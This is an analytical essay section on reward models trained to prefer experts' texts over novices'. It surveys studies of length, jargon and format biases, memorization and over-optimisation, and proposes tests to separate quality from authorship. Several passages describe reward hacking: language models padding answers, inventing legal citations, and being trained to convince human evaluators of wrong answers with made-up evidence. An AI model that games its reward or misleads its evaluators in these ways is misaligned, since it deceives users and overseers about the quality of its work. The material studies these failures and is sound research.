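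Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used GPT-5-Chat as the expert and trained the discriminator with the Bradley–Terry loss, updating it as the language model improved. A 14B model's score, as rated by GPT-4o, rose from 50.0 to 52.1, about level with GPT-5-Chat's 51.7. When they instead trained a discriminator in advance and froze it, the language model produced answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words) after about 300 steps, far longer than the expert's.

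A discriminator that is still being trained can learn to associate overlong answers with the language model, so those answers stop getting high scores. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also keeps the language model's earlier answers in the discriminator's training data to make the reward more stable. A reward model trained once on an archive of expert and novice texts is like a frozen discriminator.

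Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, used texts by people as the demonstrations. In one experiment, the discriminator compared programmers' bug fixes with a model's. A model trained on the discriminator's reward alone learned to make small edits, as the programmers did, but it didn't fix more bugs. The size of an edit is easy to see in the text, but checking whether the program works takes a test or careful reasoning. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only fixes that passed the tests, the share of bugs fixed rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small.

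They had a similar problem with stories. A discriminator that read the full text relied heavily on length, so they gave it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead. Training became more stable, and the generated stories won more often when a judge model compared them with human-written ones.

A discriminator can learn to reward correct answers if it can check them. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) had their discriminator reason about two answers before deciding which was the expert's, and allowed it to declare a tie. In Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines four numbers to make 24, the model trained with this discriminator solved 54.4% of problems, close to the 57.7% reached with an automatic checker and well above the 40.4% from DPO on pairs that always favoured the expert.

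The gap was wider on harder mathematics. A 7B model solved 57.5% of the problems after training with the reasoning discriminator and 36.9% after DPO, which was worse than the 44.2% it scored before any training. Tests with a 1.5B model suggest that the reasoning and the ties both mattered. Its accuracy was 41.3% with the complete method, 38.6% without ties and 35.9% when the discriminator didn't reason. The discriminator saw only the answers, not the steps that led to them, and answers in Countdown can't differ much in style.

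Poems can't be checked against a correct answer. GPT-5 chose the trained 7B model's poem over the expert's in 25.0% of comparisons, compared with 5.9% for a model that had imitated the experts. The discriminator could have produced this improvement by recognising good poetry or by recognising the experts' habits. GPT-5's choices don't show which, because GPT-5 may also favour those habits.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that treating all expert text as good and all model text as bad encourages a discriminator to learn style. They therefore also count a model's solution as good if its final answer matches the expert's, and they add damaged versions of the experts' solutions as bad examples. Expert and model writing then appear among both the good and the bad examples, so style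 predicts the label much less well.

On school mathematics problems with solutions written by people, a 7B model trained this way solved 85.8%, compared with 70.1% for one trained to imitate the solutions. The method beat imitation in seven of nine combinations of model and task. Because it wasn't compared with plain source labels, we can't tell how much of the gain came from mixing the authors. The method also needs a final answer to compare, which a tutor's reply to a pupil usually doesn't have.

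## Length, format, jargon and other cues to the author

Reward models can come to favour features that readers don't value, such as padding, even when people have read and compared both texts. Most of the evidence on these features comes from labels chosen by a person or a language model judging the texts. Credential-based labels are assigned without judging the texts, so a reward model trained on them could favour the same features more strongly, or penalise them.

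### Changing one feature at a time

A reward model that scores long answers highly may be rewarding their length or the extra information in them. To separate the two, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer to magnify one feature, and then rewrite it again to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites, so both carried the traces of rewriting. The features were length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. Three people judged each pair, and the study used the majority's choice.

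The four reward models tested chose the magnified version more than 60% of the time on average, and disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They chose the lengthened answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. They chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but people mostly agreed with that preference.

Jargon and vagueness matter most for labels based on credentials, because technical words and a broad overview can both make a writer sound like an expert. On these two features, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The models showed little preference either way on jargon, choosing the version with more of it in 47.5% of pairs, while people usually preferred the version with less and chose the other in only 20.9%.

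The human judgments have weaknesses too. Members of the public judged the jargon pairs, and specialists might have preferred the technical versions. The agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that all three judges made the same choice in only about a third of those pairs. Three of the researchers themselves judged the vagueness pairs.

The training data partly explain the results. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the pairs used to train these reward models. When only one text in a pair contained jargon, judges had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and when only one was structured, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In ordinary data, jargon may accompany real knowledge, so judges can choose texts that contain jargon without liking the jargon itself. On the rewritten pairs, where little else differed, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's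 choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

### Retraining on rewritten pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither text had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected text, and kept the original label. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature were enough to change the reward models' choices.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
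|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, the reward models chose the response with more jargon in about 23% of pairs, close to the human figure.

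The new pairs always put the feature in the rejected text, so they train a reward model to penalize the feature even though it is often just irrelevant. Penalizing jargon matches these readers' preferences, since they disliked it. But they liked lists, and penalizing those may be why agreement on structure got slightly worse.

### How few pairs it takes

Judges prefer some formats to others. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted formats in several sets of preference pairs. Among answers that users of a public chatbot site had compared, 39% of the preferred ones and 32% of the others contained a list. The difference was larger when GPT-4 was the judge, at 62% against 50% for lists and 43% against 17% for bold text.

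They also measured how much data it takes to create such a preference. They started with pairs that GPT-4 had labelled and deleted those containing the format. Then they added pairs of answers that were identical except for the format, and always marked the formatted answer as chosen. Like source labels, the labels on the added pairs follow a rule rather than anyone's judgment of the answers.

| Added pairs, as a share of the original data | Reward model chooses bold text | Reward model chooses lists |
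|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

Adding one pair for about every 700 original pairs raised the preference for lists by 20 percentage points. The added pairs probably have such a large effect because everything except the format cancels in the loss, so the reward model can fit the label only by rewarding the format.

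Expert and novice texts differ in many ways at once, so a reward model learns less about any one difference from a single pair. But there are far more of these pairs than Zhang and colleagues added for any one format. In the earlier "Good try" example, only the novice's reply opens with the phrase in about 20% of pairs, which is about 14 times the largest share they added.

### Learning from the exceptions

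A reward model that relies on a shortcut will get some training pairs wrong, and these exceptions can push it towards something better. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models of up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, with readers' votes as the labels. (The site shows each author's reputation beside the answer, so standing may have swayed some votes.)

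The voters tended to favour longer answers, and the reward models relied on length more than the voters did. Early in training, one model was right on 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. As training continued, the first figure stayed about the same and the second slowly rose. The reward models relied less on length as their size and training data increased.

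This is consistent with the earlier result that more pairs can't remove a marker's weight from a reward model trained on credential-based labels. More data brings a reward model closer to the best possible reward for its labels. With good judged labels, that reward may give length little weight, but with credential-based labels it is the one that recognises the author. Credential-based data also contain exceptions to any one marker, such as a long reply from a teacher where teachers mostly write short ones. But the reward model can fit that pair by using another marker, because the expert wins every pair.

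A reward model can also memorise exceptions one by one. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model on 25 different subsets of each of two datasets. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from five. For every pair they calculated

memorization = average P(correct label), pair in training − average P(correct label), pair held out.

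If the reward model gives a pair's correct label a probability of 0.9 when trained on that pair and 0.3 when trained without it, the pair's memorization is 0.6. Verhoeven and colleagues then trained a small network to predict memorization from features of the texts and the people who judged them, and estimated how much each group of features contributed.

In PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people from 38 countries rated answers by 21 language models, the strongest predictor was which model had written each answer. It contributed nearly twice as much as the next strongest, the difference between the two ratings. The reward model was not given the names of the models, so it must have relied on traces in the text. It learned to favour certain models. When one of those models lost, the reward model usually still ranked the pair correctly if it had trained on it, but did much worse if it hadn't.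 It also learned to favour longer answers, and memorised pairs in which they lost.

This preference for certain models had some basis, because people mostly favoured the same ones. A strong model's name, like a credential, is a reasonable guide to quality, but it is wrong when the weaker source wrote the better text. In PRISM, the human ratings at least recorded those cases. Labels based on the source would have marked the stronger model's answer as chosen every time, leaving no exceptions for the reward model to learn or memorise.

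In the second dataset, a single language model wrote all the answers, so its style couldn't predict which answer won. Memorization depended most on how strongly people preferred one answer over the other, followed by who the users were. It was high for people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics, and concluded that the reward models had memorized an artifact of how the dataset was built.

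That reading is uncertain. When the researchers held out one of these users, most of the others normally stayed in the training data. A reward model that had learned what the group had in common should therefore have predicted the held-out user fairly well. High memorization suggests that the model was learning individuals' choices, perhaps because those choices were unusual or inconsistent. The study also finds associations rather than causes. The researchers trained for three passes through the data although accuracy peaked after one, and the extra passes encourage memorization.

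### Favouring one model's writing

Other researchers have looked for the same preference in reward models that developers already use. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, compared reward models' scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers without knowing which models wrote them. For two models with ratings R₁ and R₂, the expected share of wins for the first is

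1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)),

so a model rated 70 points below another should win about 40% of the time. Scores and ratings agreed well overall, but some models got much higher scores than their ratings justified. One version of Gemma 2 sometimes scored above much stronger models. The overrated models had all been through preference training themselves, so they may have learned habits that reward models like.

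To correct this, Zhu and colleagues added a constant to the overrated model's scores that made its share of wins match the ratings. They used the corrected scores to relabel pairs of answers to 20,000 prompts, then retrained the reward model. On a test of chat answers, one reward model's accuracy rose from 68.7% to 73.9%, while retraining on uncorrected labels raised it only to 68.9%. The average gain across five reward models and all subjects was only 0.74 percentage points.

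The constant changes the score of every answer by that model equally, regardless of quality. It also makes the reward model match voters who themselves favor lists and bold text. A developer could apply the method to experts and novices, but would first need blind comparisons to show how often the experts should win.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured how typical a text is of a particular model's writing, whoever wrote it. For model m, they calculated

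log P_m(y | x) / (number of bytes in y)

and subtracted the median of the same figure for a panel of other models. A positive result means that the text is more typical of m than of the others. They did this for ten language models and 4,800 texts, and compared the results with the scores of five reward models.

The average strength of the correlation was only about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. Part of the correlation could be justified, since text typical of a strong model may also be better text. The correlation would be far higher for a credential-based label, because the log density ratio that best predicts the author is nearly the same quantity as the one Fein and colleagues use. Theirs differs in that it adjusts for length and compares one model with several.

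Some researchers were able to correct simpler biases by finding and removing a direction in the reward model's internal features, for example one that separates wordy answers from concise ones. They conclude that this can't work for model-specific style, because style is entangled with content and depends on the prompt. An expert's style is probably at least as hard to remove.

### How experts' writing differs from novices'

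Research on expert and novice prose gives no single list of markers, and the results for jargon are mixed. The study of online medical advice found that long words helped readers tell doctors from laypeople. *It's not just a phase*, a study of text simplification, cites research that links experience with more sophisticated vocabulary and more complex sentences. But experienced writers also tend to suit a text better to its readers, which could mean plainer words for a child or a patient.

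Columbia Business School describes other research on the titles of 64,000 dissertations and master's theses, which found that authors from lower-ranked universities used more jargon and acronyms. In four further studies with 1,500 participants, low status caused people to use more of both. If a developer used the ranking of an author's university as the credential, the reward model might therefore give lower scores to text with jargon.

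Novices can also use an expert's vocabulary. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), people took a test with the help of an AI assistant. The novices' questions to the assistant were longer than the experts', contained more jargon and seemed more expert, largely because the novices had repeated the wording of the test. This finding is about questions, but a novice who copies from a textbook or a prompt could produce the same effect in an answer.

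In academic writing, citations may be a marker of expertise. According to *Citation practices in applied linguistics*, more expert groups of writers tend to cite more often and to comment more on what they cite. A citation helps a reader who looks up the source, but a reward model that never checks sources could reward an irrelevant or invented citation as much as a relevant, real one.

Some apparent differences between authors come from the kind of text they are writing. *Automatic jargon identifier for scientists engaging with the public* describes how popular science writing replaces technical terms with everyday ones and tends to remove hedges, words that express uncertainty. If the expert texts come from journals and the novice texts from popular websites, a reward model could learn to favour hedges and jargon, even if the same scientists would write differently for the public.

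### When the usual bias reverses

Experts may write shorter, plainer and more cautious answers than novices. A teacher, for example, may reply to a pupil with one brief question. None of these comparisons shows whether experts generally do this when they and novices answer the same prompt. Where they do, credential-based labels would push a reward model away from the length and jargon that labels based on judging the answers often encourage.

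Suppose novice tutors' replies average 40 words and teachers' replies 30, with a standard deviation of 10 words in both groups, and length is independent of everything else. The reward that best fits the labels then falls by 1 for every 10 extra words. If two replies are otherwise equally typical of teachers and one is 20 words longer, the reward model gives the longer one a 12% chance of being better.

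A bias against length can be as harmful as a bias towards it. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school mathematics, using correct answers of about 170 words, wordier versions of about 480 words, and wrong answers of about 180 words. An older reward model favoured the wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Credential-based labels could cause the same mistake wherever experts write briefly.

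Reward models' preference about hedging could reverse in a similar way. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. Adding the phrase to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. If experts hedge more than novices, credential-based labels would counteract this bias. But experts presumably hedge where the evidence is uncertain, and a reward model that learned only to favor the phrase would also reward it in answers to settled questions, such as the sum of 1/2 and 1/3.

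Developers therefore have to measure the direction of each difference in their own data, for example by counting how often the expert's text is longer or has more jargon, hedges, lists or citations than the novice's. With 400 pairs, each percentage has a sampling error of about five points either way. Counting separately for each kind of prompt helps, because experts who write more than novices for colleagues but less for beginners could show no difference overall. Even if the counts for a feature are equal, the reward model can still give it weight because of correlation leakage.

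## What happens when a system is optimised against such a reward

Selecting outputs by a reward model's score, or training a model to increase that score, favours outputs that score unusually highly. A flaw in the reward model can therefore have a large effect even if it rarely changes which of two ordinary texts scores higher. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving the quality the developers wanted it to measure.

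The arithmetic below applies directly to credential-based labels, but the experiments apply only by analogy because their rewards come from judged preferences, other models or hand-written rules.

### Choosing the best of many outputs

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n outputs and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. When experts led novices by 0.5 in quality and 2 in style, the reward 0.5q + 2s best predicted which author was the expert. If quality and style vary independently among the language model's outputs, each with a standard deviation of 1, this reward has a correlation of 0.24 with quality and 0.97 with style.

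The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen output's reward is that far above average, and its expected gain in each feature is about 2.5 standard deviations times that feature's correlation with the reward.

| Outputs sampled (n) | Gain in style | Gain in quality | Gain in quality if selected on quality itself |
|---|---|---|---|
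| 10 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Mild selection raises quality, so it can look successful. A developer who compared the chosen outputs with random ones would find an improvement, much as professional writers tended to prefer the edits a reward model scored highest. The comparison wouldn't show that selecting on quality itself would have raised it four times as much.

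*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that if a reward equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, expected quality always rises with the reward. Optimising an imperfect reward therefore does not necessarily make quality fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, or fall from the start, depending on how the reward's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

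### When quality falls

Best-of-n sampling can only pick from texts that the language model already writes, whereas training can change the model's style without changing its quality. A model can probably learn to use longer words or a more confident tone more easily than it can learn to explain things better. In the reward 0.5q + 2s, style (s) counts four times as much as quality (q), so training could make quality worse and still raise the score.

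Too much style can also harm a text. Suppose a developer trains the language model on this reward with a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the starting model. If both features follow normal distributions and training reaches its optimum, average quality rises by 0.5/β and average style by 2/β. Now suppose that a text whose style lies s standard deviations from the model's original average loses 0.05s² of its value to the reader. The average value changes by

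0.5/β − 0.2/β².

The reader's gain is highest, at 0.31, when β = 0.8. At β = 0.4 the texts are worth no more than before training, and at smaller values they are worth less, even though the reward keeps rising.

The weight on quality can also be negative. When quality (q) and style (s) had a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the best predictor of the author was −0.67q + 2.33s. If the language model's outputs have the same correlation, selecting the highest-scoring of 100 outputs still raises quality by 0.6, because better texts also tend to have more of the style. If quality and style are independent in its outputs, the same selection lowers quality by 0.7.

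Testing on held-out pairs does not reveal this, because the reward with the negative weight does as well as 0.5q + 2s on both cross-group and within-group pairs.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that after a reward model is corrected for a single bias, no score on a fixed set of test texts can show whether the correction worked, shifted the problem to another feature or lowered quality, even if the true quality of every text is known. In one experiment, they trained a language model on an ordinary preference-based reward with an added penalty for length. The answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

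### From three headings to eighty-one

Geng and colleagues showed how far training can overshoot in an experiment with bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer, and they trained copies of it on answers with a fixed number of headings.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with three | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with two | 2.9 |
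| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three preferred to three | 6.1 |

The model that had learned to prefer three headings to two turned nearly every word into a heading.

Imitation raises the probability of the example answers, and its loss is lowest when the model writes headings as often as the examples do. A model that starts at 5.9 therefore moves down towards three. (Imitation can overshoot too. Copying answers with nine headings took the model to 24.6.)

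DPO has no such target, which is why teacher-over-novice pairs pushed the use of "Good try" below the teachers' own rate in the earlier example. Suppose the score rises by w for each heading. The loss for a pair with three headings and two is

−log σ(3w − 2w) = −log σ(w),

which is the same as for a pair with 13 headings and 12. Training lowers the loss by raising w, and nothing in the pairs indicates where more headings stop being better.

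Even a small w can have a large effect. If the number of headings follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, a rise in the mean from 5.9 to 81.1 means that each extra heading makes an answer about 14 times as probable relative to the starting model. With β = 0.1, this requires w = 0.1 × log 14 = 0.26. The reward model would then give the correct label a probability of only 57%, so further training would still lower the loss.

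### Over-optimisation curves

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as a fall in true reward while the reward that a system optimises rises. Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of this effect. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of texts by scoring both texts in each pair, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and measured the result with the large one.

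They expressed the amount of optimisation as a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence. This divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the optimised system's outputs, so it measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for n = 100 and 10 for n = 60,000. The true reward followed two formulas:

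Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. With both methods, the true reward rises and then falls, peaking at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n sampling and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

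In the example where too much style harms the text, the value to the reader is about 0.34d − 0.09d², which is a curve of the first kind. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may always be better in the training data but stop being better beyond some length.

Larger reward models and more labels gave better results in these experiments, where the large reward model's labels were right by definition. This result may not carry over to credential-based labels, which mainly teach a reward model to recognise experts. Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

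DPO can also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Models with less capacity exaggerated length more, and correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation.

More recent systems show the same pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a language model to satisfy lists of written criteria for medical answers. On a separate set of medical questions, the model's true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while its score under the kind of reward used in training rose to 72%.

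### Equal accuracy, different habits

The reward can become misleading even when quality doesn't fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on pairs labelled by two larger reward models. They then trained language models for 600 steps against each of two small reward models, one built on Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.2, both with 79.8% accuracy on held-out pairs. They used the larger reward models' average score as the measure of true quality.

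True quality rose and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues measured how much of the reward's gain had no matching gain in quality:

1 − (gain in true quality / gain in reward), with both gains in standard deviations.

By the end this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the language model and reward model. In one run it grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which Gao and colleagues left out of most of their experiments.

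The two reward models were equally accurate, but the models trained against them developed different habits. Wang and colleagues asked the trained models about 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that don't exist, along with ordinary factual questions.

| Language models | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left ordinary factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 83–95% | 10–21% |
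| Trained on the Qwen-based reward | 97–100% | 10% |
| Trained on the Llama-based reward | 17–30% | 67–98% |

Models trained on the Llama-based reward typically explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. Neither reward model checked facts. When a user suggested a wrong answer, both scored replies that accepted it about the same as replies that didn't, while the larger reward models scored the accepting replies much lower.

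Experts give specific details and refer people to reliable sources, so both habits can make a writer sound like an expert. A reward model trained on credential-based labels could encourage either one, and its accuracy on held-out pairs wouldn't show which.

### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on legal questions with a reward that depended only on the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer, all features associated with experts. They wrote this reward by hand, so the experiment applies to a learned reward model only if that model has learned nothing about quality.

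After training, accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions had fallen from 50% to 7.2%. Nearly all of the loss came from missing answers, as the share of replies that included the required line with a yes or no fell from 90% to 10.9%. Citations per reply rose from 0.06 to 0.61, legal terms from 0.09 to 1.08 and average length from 107 to 193 words.

Replies were limited to 256 tokens, and the reward favoured even longer ones, so many were probably cut off before reaching the answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer. It may not have lost any legal knowledge. About 35 replies still gave an answer, and 66% of those were right, compared with 56% before training, but that is too few replies to be sure.

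Sahoo and Shenk extracted case names from the trained model's replies to one set of test questions, and every name passed an automatic check of its form. Neither the check nor the reward could distinguish real cases from invented ones.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Optimisation can also make mistakes harder for people to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The reward came from a reward model trained on labels for either this task or general chatbot answers. In the other, the model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed two simple tests.

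People then had at most three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten to judge each program. Training the model made them 6 to 14 percentage points more likely to approve its outputs, although the outputs were hardly more correct. They also approved more of the incorrect outputs.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
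| Passages, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the tests that the evaluators wrote.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) examined the code and found that the reward models for the passage task were never given the passage. They received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could reward a convincing argument but had no way to check it. The language model was given only the beginning of each passage, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

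Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but perhaps not all of the original result. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or do any new training on programs.

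Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because people often lack time to check a long source. The paper doesn't mention this choice, and the critics seem right that the passage results provide little evidence about training in which the reward model has the information it needs.

The results are still relevant to reward models that lack information the expert has. A teacher may choose a question because of something in the child's earlier work. If the reward model is given only the reply, it can't assess whether the question suits the child, so it can only reward questions that look like a teacher's. More teacher-over-novice pairs wouldn't supply the missing information. A larger reward model may contain more knowledge of mathematics or medicine, but it would still lack facts about a particular pupil or patient that weren't in its input.

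### Nonsense essays with high marks

Automated essay graders had a similar weakness long before language models, even though their training scores came from people who had read the essays. The US-based Educational Testing Service (ETS) uses a grader called e-rater. Its linear formula combines measures such as word length, word rarity and the number of grammatical errors, with weights that bring its scores close to those of human readers.

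In 2014, Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three students built the BABEL generator, which turns up to three keywords into an essay of grammatical nonsense. "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" is a typical sentence. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), Perelman reports submitting 38 of these essays to a practice website for an American graduate admissions test. The automated scorer, E-rater, gave 16 of them a 6, the highest score, and 14 of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long.

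ETS's own researchers confirmed the problem. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), Cahill, Chodorow and Flor generated 106,239 BABEL essays, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. The essays had varied sentences, sophisticated words and no spelling mistakes, and e-rater's linear formula added up these apparent strengths.

Cahill and colleagues then trained a classifier on the same measures to separate BABEL essays from students' essays. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays, partly because BABEL's vocabulary was so unusual that its scores on that measure didn't overlap with the students'. The measures contained enough information to detect the nonsense, but a linear formula can't raise an essay's score for a moderate amount of a feature and lower it for too much.

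A milder test showed little sign of this. Cahill and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that replaced up to 5% of the words in students' essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and between 80% and 90% of the scores didn't change.

The new classifier flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 real essays, and human readers had given nearly all of those the lowest marks or refused to score them. Perelman objects that it solves the wrong problem, because no student can run BABEL during an exam. Students can, however, memorise long words and pad their essays, and the classifier would probably miss that. Training gives a language model far more opportunity to find such tricks than any student has. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, each training run scored about 307,000 answers.

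## Tests that separate quality from authorship, and ways to correct the data

A reward model that learned quality and one that learned to recognise experts can make the same choices on most pairs of expert and novice texts. To tell them apart, a developer needs cases where they would behave differently.

| Test | If the reward model learned quality | If it learned to recognise authors |
|---|---|---|
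| Within-group pairs that people judged blind | Usually picks the better text | Does little better than chance |
| Cross-group pairs that the expert lost | Picks the novice's text | Picks the expert's text |
| Comparison with an authorship detector on judged pairs | Beats the detector | Does about as well as the detector |
| Comparison with a style-only classifier on judged pairs | Beats the classifier | Makes mostly the same choices |
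| Paraphrases of both texts | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy falls |
| Expert content in novice style against novice content in expert style | Picks the expert content | Picks the expert style |

### How many pairs the judges must read

In the two-feature example, the reward 0.5q + 2s picked the better text in 58% of within-group pairs. To distinguish 58% from chance, a developer needs about 300 pairs. This gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level:

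n = ((1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.58 · 0.42)) / (0.58 − 0.5))² ≈ 304.

Detecting larger differences takes fewer pairs, and about 60 are enough to tell 75% from 58%. But these numbers are correct only if the judges are always right. If the judges pick the better text 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the reward model's, a reward model with 58% accuracy will agree with them only 55% of the time. The developer then needs about 850 pairs.

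Pairs in which the novice wrote the better text give a much clearer result. In the same example, these make up 36% of cross-group pairs, and the reward 0.5q + 2s scores the novice's text higher in only 11% of them. A reward based on quality alone would score it higher in all of them, so a few dozen such pairs would be enough to tell the two rewards apart.

Pairs in which the novice wrote the better text are hard to identify. If a single judge is right 80% of the time, the expert's text is actually better in 31% of the pairs where the judge prefers the novice's. Requiring two independent judges to agree reduces this to 10%.

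An authorship detector is a useful baseline, as it was for the writing-quality models. Comparing it with a reward model trained only on credential-based labels doesn't reveal much, since that model is itself a kind of authorship detector. The comparison is more useful after a correction, because if the reward model still does no better than the detector on judged pairs, the correction probably hasn't worked.

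### A worked example of the style and paraphrase tests

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, used both tests to check a benchmark of 2,830 pairs for shortcuts. One language model wrote both texts in each pair, the chosen one to meet a particular user's requirements and the rejected one to avoid them, so the pairs don't involve author credentials.

Two simple classifiers were trained to tell chosen from rejected texts by style alone. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and was right 61% to 65% of the time, depending on the subject. The other used five measures, including length and punctuation, and was right 62% to 65% of the time.

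Ma and colleagues conclude that style can't reliably separate the two kinds of text. But the six reward models in their paraphrase test averaged only 60% to 68% on the same benchmark, about the same as a classifier that ignored content. A reward model could therefore have reached its score through style. This doesn't prove that the reward models relied on style, because the classifiers had trained on pairs from the benchmark and the reward models hadn't.

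In the paraphrase test, another language model reworded every text and changed its sentence structure while keeping the meaning. The reward models' accuracy changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. That is better evidence against a shortcut, if the paraphrases removed the differences in style.

As evidence that they did, Ma and colleagues report that the word overlap between the two texts in a pair fell from 0.40 to 0.34. However, lower overlap means the texts became less alike, and a shortcut depends on differences between them. A paraphrase can also leave length and order unchanged. Rerunning the style classifiers on the paraphrased texts would be a more direct check. The accuracies on the original texts also differ from the paper's main results by up to 6.5 points. This difference is unexplained and is larger than any change from paraphrasing.

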